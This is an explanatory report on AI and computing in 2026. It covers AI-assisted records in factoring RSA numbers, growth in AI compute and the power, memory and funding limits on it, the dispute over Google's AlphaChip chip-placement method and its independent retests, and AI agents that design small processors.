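Researchers used the sieve in 2020 to factor an 829-bit number. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), the work would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years, and it was spread over tens of thousands of machines. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026. Stephen Weis of Anthropic set the second record by factoring an 896-bit number. Claude adapted the 2020 open-source program to run on GPUs, and Weis ran it at low priority on up to 2,048 of them when Anthropic's regular jobs left them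 idle. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) stresses that the sieve itself became no faster.

*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. By the formula, factoring the 896-bit number required about 18,000 core-years, nearly seven times as much work as the 2020 record. Each GPU therefore did the work of roughly 600 of the older processor cores.

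Many websites use 2,048-bit keys. *Is RSA broken?*, a site that tracks such attacks, estimates that these are 3.5×10<sup>10</sup> times harder to factor than the 896-bit number. At Weis's rate, one key would take a million GPUs about a million years. Older 1,024-bit keys are only about 30 times harder than the record, so a large data centre could factor one in months. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the agents, working with cryptographers, also found a cheaper way to attack 1,024-bit keys. The 2,048-bit keys remain secure against both advances, but nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible, and such a method would threaten them more than any realistic number of chips.

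### Experiments and missing data

Sometimes calculation is only a small part of the work. An oil company can use a supercomputer to choose where to drill, but must drill to find out whether the choice was right. Thompson and colleagues cite average costs of $4.9 million to $8.3 million for a well on land and $650 million for one at sea. If a project needs three months of calculation and nine months of drilling or laboratory work, unlimited compute shortens it to nine months. Compute can save more time if better predictions let researchers skip some experiments.

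A lack of data imposes a similar limit. The weather networks that Kiefer and colleagues studied learned from records of 1979 to 2016. Developers can train a larger network on those 38 years, but they cannot recover measurements that nobody took. Simulations can fill some gaps where scientists already know the underlying equations, but otherwise simulated data can only repeat the assumptions that went into it.

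### Work that is hard to check

A proposed factorisation is easy to check. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives two 135-digit numbers, which anyone can multiply to confirm the result. Checking a new argument can take much longer than finding it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model found an improved attack while working on AES, a widely used cipher. According to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, the idea came within three days, but Anthropic's researchers then spent hundreds of hours validating it and writing it up. A market analysis or a research plan may have no definite test, and experts may disagree about which of two versions is better.

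In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. The gap is to be expected, because developers use compute for reinforcement learning and repeated attempts, which both depend on a reliable way to check the results. Without one, more compute may only produce more output for people to read.

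In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two highest scorers on its Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This shows that a record score on benchmarks, most of which have definite answers, does not guarantee acceptable professional work. But the tasks came from a single organisation, and the result doesn't show how close the models came to the standard. It also doesn't show whether they failed because the work was hard to check or for some other reason, such as not knowing how the organisation does things.

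The boundary between the two kinds of task can also move. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of one of his informal proofs and verifying it. Within five years, models were finding proofs themselves and writing them in Lean for a computer to check. Mathematics was unusually well suited to this change because mathematicians already agreed on what counts as a proof. Developers who want similar progress in business strategy or research planning would first need people to agree on what makes the work good.

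## How fast is AI computing capacity growing, and what limits it?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the compute used to train the largest language models is growing about fivefold. Better chips account for less than half of the growth in each. Most of it comes from higher spending. Electric power, memory, factory capacity and money all limit that spending.

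### What the growth figures measure

The table gives estimates by Epoch AI, with growth rates and doubling times converted into each other where it published only one.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the largest language models (since 2020) | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter (since 2024) | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
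| Computing power of all AI chips available (since 2022) | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre (since August 2024) | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Electric power of the largest data centre (since mid-2024) | 2.3-fold | 10 months |

The estimate of fivefold yearly growth in training compute has a 90 percent range of four- to sixfold. Growth may have slowed recently. Our World in Data reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute, at about 9.4×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This is 1.9 times the estimate for Grok 4, released 14 months earlier, while fivefold yearly growth would have given a factor of 6.5. But about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run may be missing.

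Sales grew much faster in 2023, about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will fall towards the same rate, because recent sales make up most of the stock.

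Some AI chips have been sold but are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were in operation.

The largest data centre in September 2024, Colossus 1 in Memphis, had the computing power of 100,000 H100s. Its successor, Colossus 2, now has the equivalent of 1.5 million. Epoch AI expects the largest site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by then, so the known plans fall short of the trend.

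### More chips, better chips and longer runs

A training run's compute depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. According to Epoch AI, the length of the largest runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Training compute has grown fivefold a year and its cost about 3.5-fold, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as it did a year earlier. Dividing the growth in cost by the growth in length shows that developers' spending on chips running at the same time has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

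The same division works for other measures. In the table, the factors in each row multiply to roughly the total.

| What is growing | Total per year | From using more | From better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5 | 2.5 (spending at any one time) × 1.4 (length) | 1.4 (per dollar) |
| Chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 1.7 (spending) | 1.5 (per dollar) |
| Largest data centre | 3.3 | 2.3 (power) | 1.4 (per watt) |
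| OpenAI's total compute, 2023–2025 | 4 | 3 (power) | 1.3 (per watt) |

On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, better chips account for about a fifth of the growth in training compute and a little over two fifths of the growth in the computing capacity of chips sold. The 1.7-fold growth in spending is consistent with the largest cloud companies' investment, which has been rising by roughly 70 percent a year.

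Chip design accounts for only part of the improvement in the last column. Chips also become cheaper per operation when factories make smaller transistors, developers accept lower precision, or sellers cut their margins. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips before Rubin. Epoch AI's study of training runs used a slower rate of improvement, 1.35-fold a year.

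If AI-assisted chip design produced two years' worth of improvement every year, performance per dollar would grow 2.2-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold. With spending still growing 1.7-fold a year, the computing power of new chips would grow about 3.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

### Why peak speed misleads for inference

These figures are all based on chips' peak arithmetic speed. That is a poor guide to how fast the chips can run a trained model, because moving data often takes longer than calculating with it.

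Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model first processes all the tokens in the user's prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so each fetch takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

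One fetch can serve many users at once. Suppose each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. Ignoring other delays, moving the data takes about 869 milliseconds plus 0.5 milliseconds per user, while the arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per user. With ten users, the rack spends 874 milliseconds moving data and 15 milliseconds calculating. The two times become equal at about 870 users.

A faster chip may therefore bring no benefit. The GB300, a later Blackwell model, has 50 percent more peak speed at 4-bit precision than the GB200 but the same memory bandwidth, so it would generate text no faster when serving few users. Longer prompts also reduce output. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each prompt had 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each had 128,000.

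Agents usually work with long texts, because they keep rereading their instructions, files and earlier steps. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that such work now dominates the traffic of models in commercial use. Epoch AI built the Inference Performance Index to measure capacity for this work. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Using the index and sales data, Li finds that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Capacity for agent work per unit of 8-bit computing power therefore grew about 1.8-fold.

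Performance per watt shows a similar gap. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin does more than ten times as much agent work per watt as the previous generation, while the gain in training is up to twofold. These are Nvidia's own claims, based on an industry benchmark. Like the index, they suggest that counting FLOP understates what chip designers contribute to inference.

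Demand may be growing even faster. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process has risen about tenfold a year. This measure is imperfect because it counts tokens from small, cheap models and large models equally.

### Power, memory and factories

Epoch AI estimated the power capacity of the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1.1 gigawatts and its cost at $35 billion. One gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes. At the time, the data centre had the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips, which works out to about 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100-equivalent.

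A site of this size takes about two years to build. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site's power doubles every ten months, which means it grows more than fivefold in two years. To stay on trend, companies must arrange grid connections or their own generators for sites several times larger than any now running. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts across all its data centres at the end of 2025 and expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

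A company that can't get more power can still replace its old chips with more efficient ones. At the rates in the table above, that would raise its compute by 30 to 40 percent a year.

Better chips can also use more of the scarce parts. A GB200 has about 186 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and a GB300 has about 288. The same supply of memory would therefore equip 35 percent fewer GB300s than GB200s. Every chip also needs a processor and a place on a packaging line, so the scarcest of the three limits how many chips can be finished.

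Supply for one buyer can still rise quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs grew about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were also faster. Some of that increase may have left fewer chips for other buyers, since most of them rely on the same factories. Hourly GPU prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026, a sign that total supply was not keeping up with demand.

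### Money

Companies are on course to invest nearly $1 trillion in AI chips and data centres in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product. If this spending kept growing by 70 percent a year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8 percent of today's gross world product.

The biggest spenders are already near the limit of what they can pay from their own income. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the capital spending of the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations. Beyond that point, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use savings.

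However, Epoch AI examined Anthropic's expansion in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. Lenders and investors can cover the gap for as long as they expect AI revenue to repay them. Even if spending stopped growing, companies would still add chips every year, and each year's purchases would provide about 1.5 times as much computing power as the previous year's.

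### How long a training run can usefully last

A developer can also increase training compute by running the same chips for longer, but this stops being worthwhile after some months. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier leaves more time for training, but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run lasting *T* years delivers effective compute proportional to

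*T* × *e*<sup>−*gT*</sup>

This is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithmic efficiency triples and hardware improves 1.35-fold. Then *g* = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 14 months.

If the trend since 2020 continues, the largest runs would reach this length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster to compensate. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Anson Ho now thinks likely, the same formula gives a much shorter limit of 4.6 months.

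### When the leading developers run out of room

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total, which tripled in 2025. OpenAI did this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Together with xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, they probably used less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, other companies' models and many other applications.

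Companies can't grow faster than the world's stock of AI computing capacity for long. If two companies together start with 20 percent of the stock and grow fourfold a year while the stock triples, their share rises by a third each year and passes 80 percent within five years. If the stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent sales, they would need all of it in less than three and a half years.

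After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. If performance per dollar improved 1.5-fold a year, buyers would have to spend about 2.7 times as much each year to keep that supply growing fourfold annually. Starting from $1 trillion, annual spending would reach about $19 trillion after three years, close to a fifth of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even without that speedup, it does not expect progress to stop, since companies could still buy better chips and find better ways to use them.

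### What slower growth would do to capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. From this trend and the assumption that progress in algorithms depends on growing compute, they derive that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. They estimate that if OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, models would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than the past trend suggests.

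A simpler calculation shows why the delays can be so long. It assumes the same proportionality, and that fivefold growth in compute corresponds to a time horizon that doubles every seven months.

| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time of the time horizon | Time to go from one-day to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (trend since 2020) | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| 3.6-fold (runs stop getting longer) | 9 months | 3.2 years |
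| 2.5-fold (recent growth in chip sales) | 12 months | 4.5 years |
| 1.5-fold (better chips only) | 28 months | 10 years |

The assumption of proportionality is hard to test, because compute and algorithms improved together over the whole period. Models improved quickly in 2025 even though the compute in the largest training runs grew little, but that doesn't disprove the assumption, because OpenAI's total compute still roughly quadrupled that year. Its researchers had far more compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Nobody has yet observed how fast a leading developer's models improve when its total compute grows slowly.

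## How well do learned methods lay out chips?

Learned methods can lay out chips well enough for commercial use, and Google has used one in several generations of its TPU. But in public tests, a commercial tool usually produced layouts with less wire than Google's method did, and a technique from the 1980s often matched or beat Google's method with far less computing. Google's comparisons were more favourable to its method, but outsiders cannot repeat them because the chip designs are secret.

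### The layout problem

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing unit, and lay out each separately. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, and millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates. Short wires between these components save power and help signals arrive before the next clock tick. But packing components tightly to shorten the wires can leave too little room for the wires themselves, a problem called congestion.

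No computer can try every layout. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, point out that 1,000 groups of components can be arranged on a grid of 1,000 squares in more than 10<sup>2,500</sup> ways. A computer that checked 10<sup>18</sup> layouts every second for the age of the universe would check about 10<sup>35</sup>. Commercial software can take up to 72 hours to fully evaluate one layout.

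Layout programs therefore rely on quick estimates. They estimate the length of a connection by drawing the smallest rectangle around the components it joins and adding the rectangle's width and height. For components at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8.

*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* describes three kinds of conventional program. Simulated annealing starts with any layout and repeatedly moves or swaps components. It sometimes accepts a worse layout so that it doesn't get stuck with one that no single change can improve. Partitioning programs keep splitting the circuit into groups with few connections between them. Analytical programs turn the problem into equations, for example by treating wires as springs that pull components together. RePlAce, an analytical program from the University of California,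 San Diego, also treats components as electric charges that push each other apart.

### How AlphaChip works

Google's method, later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning and treats layout as a game:

1. The program represents the circuit as a graph. It groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters, and makes each macro and each cluster a point, with lines between connected points. A neural network turns this graph into numbers that describe each component and its connections.
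2. The program divides the block into a grid, on average about 30 squares by 30, and places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. For each macro, the network gives every square a probability, and the program rules out squares that would become too crowded.
3. Once all the macros are in place, the program positions the clusters of standard cells with simulated springs.
4. It then scores the whole layout. In the 2021 paper, the score is −(wire length) − 0.01 × (congestion) − 0.01 × (density), where congestion is the average for the most congested tenth of the grid.
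5. Training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely, and the program starts again.

The method needs tens of thousands of scored layouts to learn, so scoring each one can take only milliseconds. The score doesn't measure power or timing directly, and uses wire length as a rough guide to both.

Annealing starts from scratch on every new block, but AlphaChip can learn from earlier ones. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained the network to predict the scores of 10,000 layouts. They then trained the program to lay out 20 blocks for 48 hours, and allowed it up to six hours on each new block. Training on 20 blocks led to better layouts than training on two or five.

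### Google's results

The 2021 paper compares AlphaChip with human designers on five TPU blocks. The human layouts came from the previous TPU and had taken a team several months. The table shows how AlphaChip's layouts differed from the human ones. The last two columns show how late the slowest signal arrived, in trillionths of a second.

| Block | Wire length | Power | Slowest signal, human | Slowest signal, AlphaChip |
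|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3% | −4.0% | 136 | 84 |
| 2 | −6.1% | −12.1% | 75 | 59 |
| 3 | +0.3% | −2.8% | 18 | 11 |
| 4 | −2.3% | +1.8% | 58 | 52 |
| 5 | −3.7% | +1.5% | 107 | 68 |

Across all five blocks, AlphaChip's layouts used about 3 percent less wire and 4 percent less power than the human ones. Block 2 accounts for about four fifths of the power saving. AlphaChip's slowest signal was less late on every block, but the total lateness of all late signals was greater on three. These results support the paper's claim that the layouts were "superior or comparable", but five blocks are too few to show a reliable advantage.

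The paper also found that three of RePlAce's five layouts were unusable because signals arrived too late or the wiring was too congested. RePlAce took less than an hour on one processor, but the researchers ran it without its option for improving timing and gave it the clustered version of the circuit. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* objects to using the clustered version because RePlAce was designed for the full circuit.

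Google has used AlphaChip more widely with each TPU. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the designs sent to the factory included 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium. Google's Axion processor used seven. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that MediaTek, a large chip design company, extended the method for its most advanced chips.

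Goldie and colleagues also describe a 2020 test in which Google's engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing how each had been made. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. This is Google's best evidence that AlphaChip outperforms commercial software, but the company has not published the layouts and says that standard software licences prohibit public comparisons.

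### Doubts and the first outside test

The dispute began inside Google, where a group of researchers wrote a paper reporting that well-run annealing did better than the new method. In 2022 Google refused to let them publish it, after a review committee concluded that the paper's experiments did not support its claims. Google also fired Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineer who had worked on the paper. He sued the company, alleging fraud in the research on the new method. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct, and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee had said he had no evidence of fraud.

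Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) describe two rounds of tests at the University of California, San Diego, in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. In the first round, in 2023, they rebuilt parts of the method that Google had not fully released and ran it on public chip designs. Annealing and a tool from Cadence, a big seller of design software, generally did better. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the average times in this work were 32 hours for Google's method, 12.5 hours for annealing and 3 minutes for Cadence. It also quotes Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, who found that across 18 chips Google's method used 35 percent more wire than RePlAce, and annealing 17 percent more.

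In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined the San Diego results with those in the unpublished Google paper and concluded that Google's method was worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. He added that no reinforcement learning method finished in the top five of an open layout contest that year. His later version of the critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, also questions the method's design. AlphaChip places macros one at a time on a coarse grid, whereas annealing can move macros it has already placed and analytical tools can adjust many at once. Google's headline figure of six hours also left out the 48 hours of practice.

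### Google's reply and Nature's investigation

Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had not tested their method as published. The 2023 test left out practice on earlier blocks, which Goldie and colleagues called the method's main advantage. In their own experiment on Ariane, a public processor design, the program took 48 hours without this practice to get close to the result it could reach in six hours with it. They also objected that the test used less computing power, stopped training too early and relied on chips made with old manufacturing processes.

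Some of the people involved had a stake in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues note that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that he did not disclose in his critique that he had co-written the unpublished Google paper. Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, and Goldie and Mirhoseini had led the Google work. These interests are a good reason to prefer tests that others can repeat.

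*Nature* added a warning to the 2021 paper in September 2023 and began an investigation. According to Google, an editor wrote in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the paper's authors, who clarified their methods and released a pretrained version of AlphaChip. By then, a favourable commentary that *Nature* had printed with the original paper had been retracted by its author.

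The addendum also addressed the suspicion that AlphaChip had benefited from rough positions supplied beforehand by a commercial tool. Leaving those positions out did no harm on one further TPU block. Critics objected that one more secret block proved little. The first San Diego study had found that the positions could shorten the wires by up to 10 percent, but the second agreed with Google that leaving them out did no harm.

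*Nature* concluded that the paper needed no correction, but the journal did not rerun the method. Outsiders still had to find out how a pretrained AlphaChip would perform.

### The retest with Google's pretrained model

The second San Diego study passed peer review in December 2025. It addressed each of Google's main objections.

| Objection to the 2023 test | What the second study did |
|---|---|
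| The program had no practice on earlier blocks | Started from the version that Google had pretrained on 20 TPU blocks |
| It used 8 GPUs instead of 16, and 26 processes to generate layouts instead of 512 | Used 8 GPUs and 256 processes |
| Training stopped too early | Doubled the suggested amount of training |
| The chips used old 45- and 12-nanometre processes | Added 7-nanometre designs, including one from Google |

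The team kept 8 GPUs because Google had recommended that setup and indicated that more processes would speed up training without improving the result.

The team seems to have run AlphaChip correctly. On Google's public 7-nanometre version of the Ariane chip design, AlphaChip's placement cost was 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 in Google's published run (lower is better). Annealing reached 0.750 and used 14 percent less wire than AlphaChip, while Cadence's tool used 21 percent less.

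The team also laid out three processor designs in each of three manufacturing processes. Annealing had the lowest placement cost in six of the nine cases and AlphaChip in the other three. Annealing used less wire than the pretrained AlphaChip in seven cases, but AlphaChip had less total signal lateness in more than half of the cases. Human experts, who took under 12 hours per design, beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of the six cases with the two larger designs.

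AlphaChip also took more time and computation to run. On one of the larger designs, it took 64 hours, compared with 11 hours for annealing and 20 minutes for Cadence's tool. If one GPU counts as ten processors, it used 24 times as much computation as annealing and about 8,000 times as much as Cadence's tool.

Pretraining on earlier blocks helped less than Google had reported. On Ariane, the pretrained program took about as long to reach a good layout as one starting from scratch. Pretraining did help on an enlarged version of Ariane with 532 macros, where the program failed without it. Even there, annealing used 12 percent less wire than the pretrained program and took 10 hours instead of 189.

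### What the tests leave open

Cheng and colleagues showed that the released AlphaChip has no general advantage over good conventional tools on public designs, but not that Google's engineers were wrong to use it on TPUs. The pretrained version was trained on TPU blocks, so it may do better on new TPU blocks than on unrelated processors. Google also now recommends a newer program for placing the standard cells. Cheng and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because they wanted to judge the claims made in 2021.

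Google's use of AlphaChip in real chips is evidence that the layouts work. Google has an interest in making its TPUs efficient, and Goldie and colleagues say the TPU engineers accepted the layouts only after a long effort to win their trust. But Google's use of the layouts doesn't show how well a current commercial tool would have done on the same blocks. Someone would have to run both on the same modern TPU blocks and publish the results to settle that. As of November 2025, the San Diego team knew of no published independent reproduction of the 2021 claims.

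### Why a high score may not mean a better chip

AlphaChip learns to improve an estimate of layout quality, so its results depend on how well that estimate predicts the finished circuit. The San Diego team tested the estimate on 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane. Their correlations imply that in a random pair of these layouts, the one with the better estimate would have less wire about 70 percent of the time and use less power about 66 percent of the time. It would have better worst-case timing about 53 percent of the time, which is little better than chance.

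Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar test in 2023 because it included only layouts that already scored well. Differences between good layouts are small, which makes any relationship harder to see. But a program that has finished most of its training is choosing between good layouts, so the problem remains. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) ran six AI methods through the whole design process and also found that the usual estimates were only weakly related to the final result.

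### Learned tools beyond AlphaChip

Nvidia's PrefixRL avoids part of this problem by working on much smaller circuits, such as adders. An adder has to work out which digits to carry, and extra logic speeds this up but takes up space. PrefixRL adds or removes pieces of this logic, then runs ordinary design software to measure the circuit's area and delay. Nvidia reported that PrefixRL's best 64-bit adder was 25 percent smaller than a commercial tool's at the same speed. The saving for a whole chip would be much smaller, because adders fill only part of it. Another Nvidia program, NVCell, arranges the transistors inside standard cells. Nvidia reported that NVCell's layouts were as small as existing ones, or smaller, for more than 90 percent of the simpler cells in one library.

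Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus instead run conventional design tools with many combinations of settings and learn which ones work best. Synopsys has advertised power savings of up to 25 percent, and Cadence has advertised improvements of up to 20 percent in power, performance and area. These are the vendors' best-case figures, and the gain depends on how well engineers had chosen the settings before.

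AlphaChip's creators have since founded Ricursive Intelligence. According to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), investors valued the company at $4 billion after its first major funding round. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presents a general-purpose version of the language model behind its chip design platform. The model scored 80.5 on a test of coding agents, which is weak evidence of how well it lays out chips. OpenAI also uses language models to improve circuits, including some in its Jalapeño chip.

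Ricursive could struggle to get training data. Huxiu notes that most real designs stay inside chip companies, which may see firms like Ricursive as competitors and refuse to share them. Google had its own TPU blocks to train AlphaChip on, but a startup has to persuade other companies to share their designs.

### How much a better layout is worth

The San Diego results also show how much a large difference in layout changes the finished circuit. The table compares Cadence's layouts with those of the pretrained AlphaChip. The last column estimates the highest clock speed from the intended time between ticks plus the lateness of the slowest signal.

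| Design and process | Wire length | Power | Estimated clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | −19% | +2% | −5% |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | −30% | −3% | +6% |
| MemPool, 45 nm | −9% | −4% | +1% |
| Ariane, 12 nm | −16% | −1% | +3% |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | −34% | −5% | −3% |
| MemPool, 12 nm | −14% | −8% | −2% |

Cadence's layouts had 9 to 34 percent less wire, but power changed much less, from a 2 percent increase to an 8 percent cut. Standard cell area changed by no more than about 3 percent. Wires account for only part of a circuit's power, and better macro placement does not reduce the amount of logic the circuit needs.

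The differences in speed are too uncertain to favour either tool. When the team ran AlphaChip from scratch nine times on a 7-nanometre version of Ariane, the slowest signal was between 97 and 198 trillionths of a second late. With 900 trillionths between clock ticks, that range changes the clock speed by about 10 percent, more than any difference in the table. Power varied by well under 1 percent across the same runs.

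If a better layout cut a whole AI chip's power use by 5 percent, a data centre with a fixed power supply could run about 5 percent more chips. Computing power per watt in the largest data centres has been growing about 1.4-fold a year, so this would equal a little under two months of ordinary progress. The real gain would probably be smaller, because memory and the links between chips also use power. The next generation of chips would keep this gain, but engineers would have to improve the layout method again to get another 5 percent.

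Faster layout could be worth more than the power saving if it lets engineers test more ideas. Mirhoseini and colleagues argue that designers can't explore many architectures when evaluating each one takes months of human work, and that changing the architecture can have a much larger effect than changing the layout. Conventional tools offer this benefit too, since Cadence's tool placed the macros within two hours in every San Diego test.

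## How much of a chip can AI agents design?

AI agents can turn a short written specification for a small processor into a finished layout file in hours, and one startup reports that its AI system designed an accelerator for robots and drones in under two weeks. Large commercial chips still take a big engineering team. OpenAI used AI for parts of its Jalapeño chip, which it developed with Broadcom. On a chip design benchmark that Nvidia helped create, the best agent scored 16.6 percent.

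### How an agent works on a chip

AlphaChip handles one step of chip design. A language-model agent can work on most of the steps, because engineers write a chip's logic as code and run their design tools with typed commands, much as programmers do. *Design Conductor* describes how an agent built by the startup Verkor designed a processor:

1. The agent reads the requirements and writes a design proposal. It reviews the proposal by following example instructions through the processor one clock tick at a time.
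2. It writes the code for each part, together with a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the part and checks the outputs. It fixes each part until the tests pass.
3. It joins the parts and runs test programs on the simulated processor. It runs the same programs on Spike, an existing simulator that shows what any correct processor of this type should do, and compares the results.
4. When the two disagree, it searches the record of the circuit's signals for the first wrong value, works out the cause, changes the code and tests again.
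5. Once the programs run correctly, it uses layout software to produce the physical design. It reads the report on which signals arrive late and changes the code to speed them up.

In one run, the processor stored its third result in the wrong place. The agent traced this to a jump instruction, which tells a processor to continue from another point in the program. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump and carried it out instead of discarding it.

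The models also sometimes mistakenly treated hardware code as if it ran line by line like software. They once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster, but the timing reports showed otherwise. Such errors wasted time and tokens but did little harm, because the agent could measure the result.

### Why checking takes most of the effort

Nobody can test a chip on every possible input. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. Verkor's agent tested one such circuit on 918,000 pairs, some random and some chosen because they often cause errors. A processor is harder to test than an adder, because its response also depends on what it did before. Engineers can sometimes use formal verification instead, which proves mathematically that a circuit has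 a given property for every input, but someone still has to choose the right properties.

The table gives figures from *Design Conductor 2.0* for five designs, with running times worked out from the 12 hours that the processor took.

| Design | Cost of tokens, relative to the processor | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore, a simple processor | 1 | 12 hours |
| New feature for a network switch | 0.8 | 4 hours |
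| Adder for decimal numbers | 2.1 | 9 hours |
| Encryption circuit | 4 | 48 hours |
| VerTQ, part of an AI accelerator | 12 | 80 hours |

The adder cost twice as much as a whole processor, although a newer version of the agent designed it. Most of the cost was for testing, and Verkor had also asked for a very high clock speed. Across its work, Verkor found that verification and getting signals to arrive on time used the most tokens, as they take the most labour in a human team.

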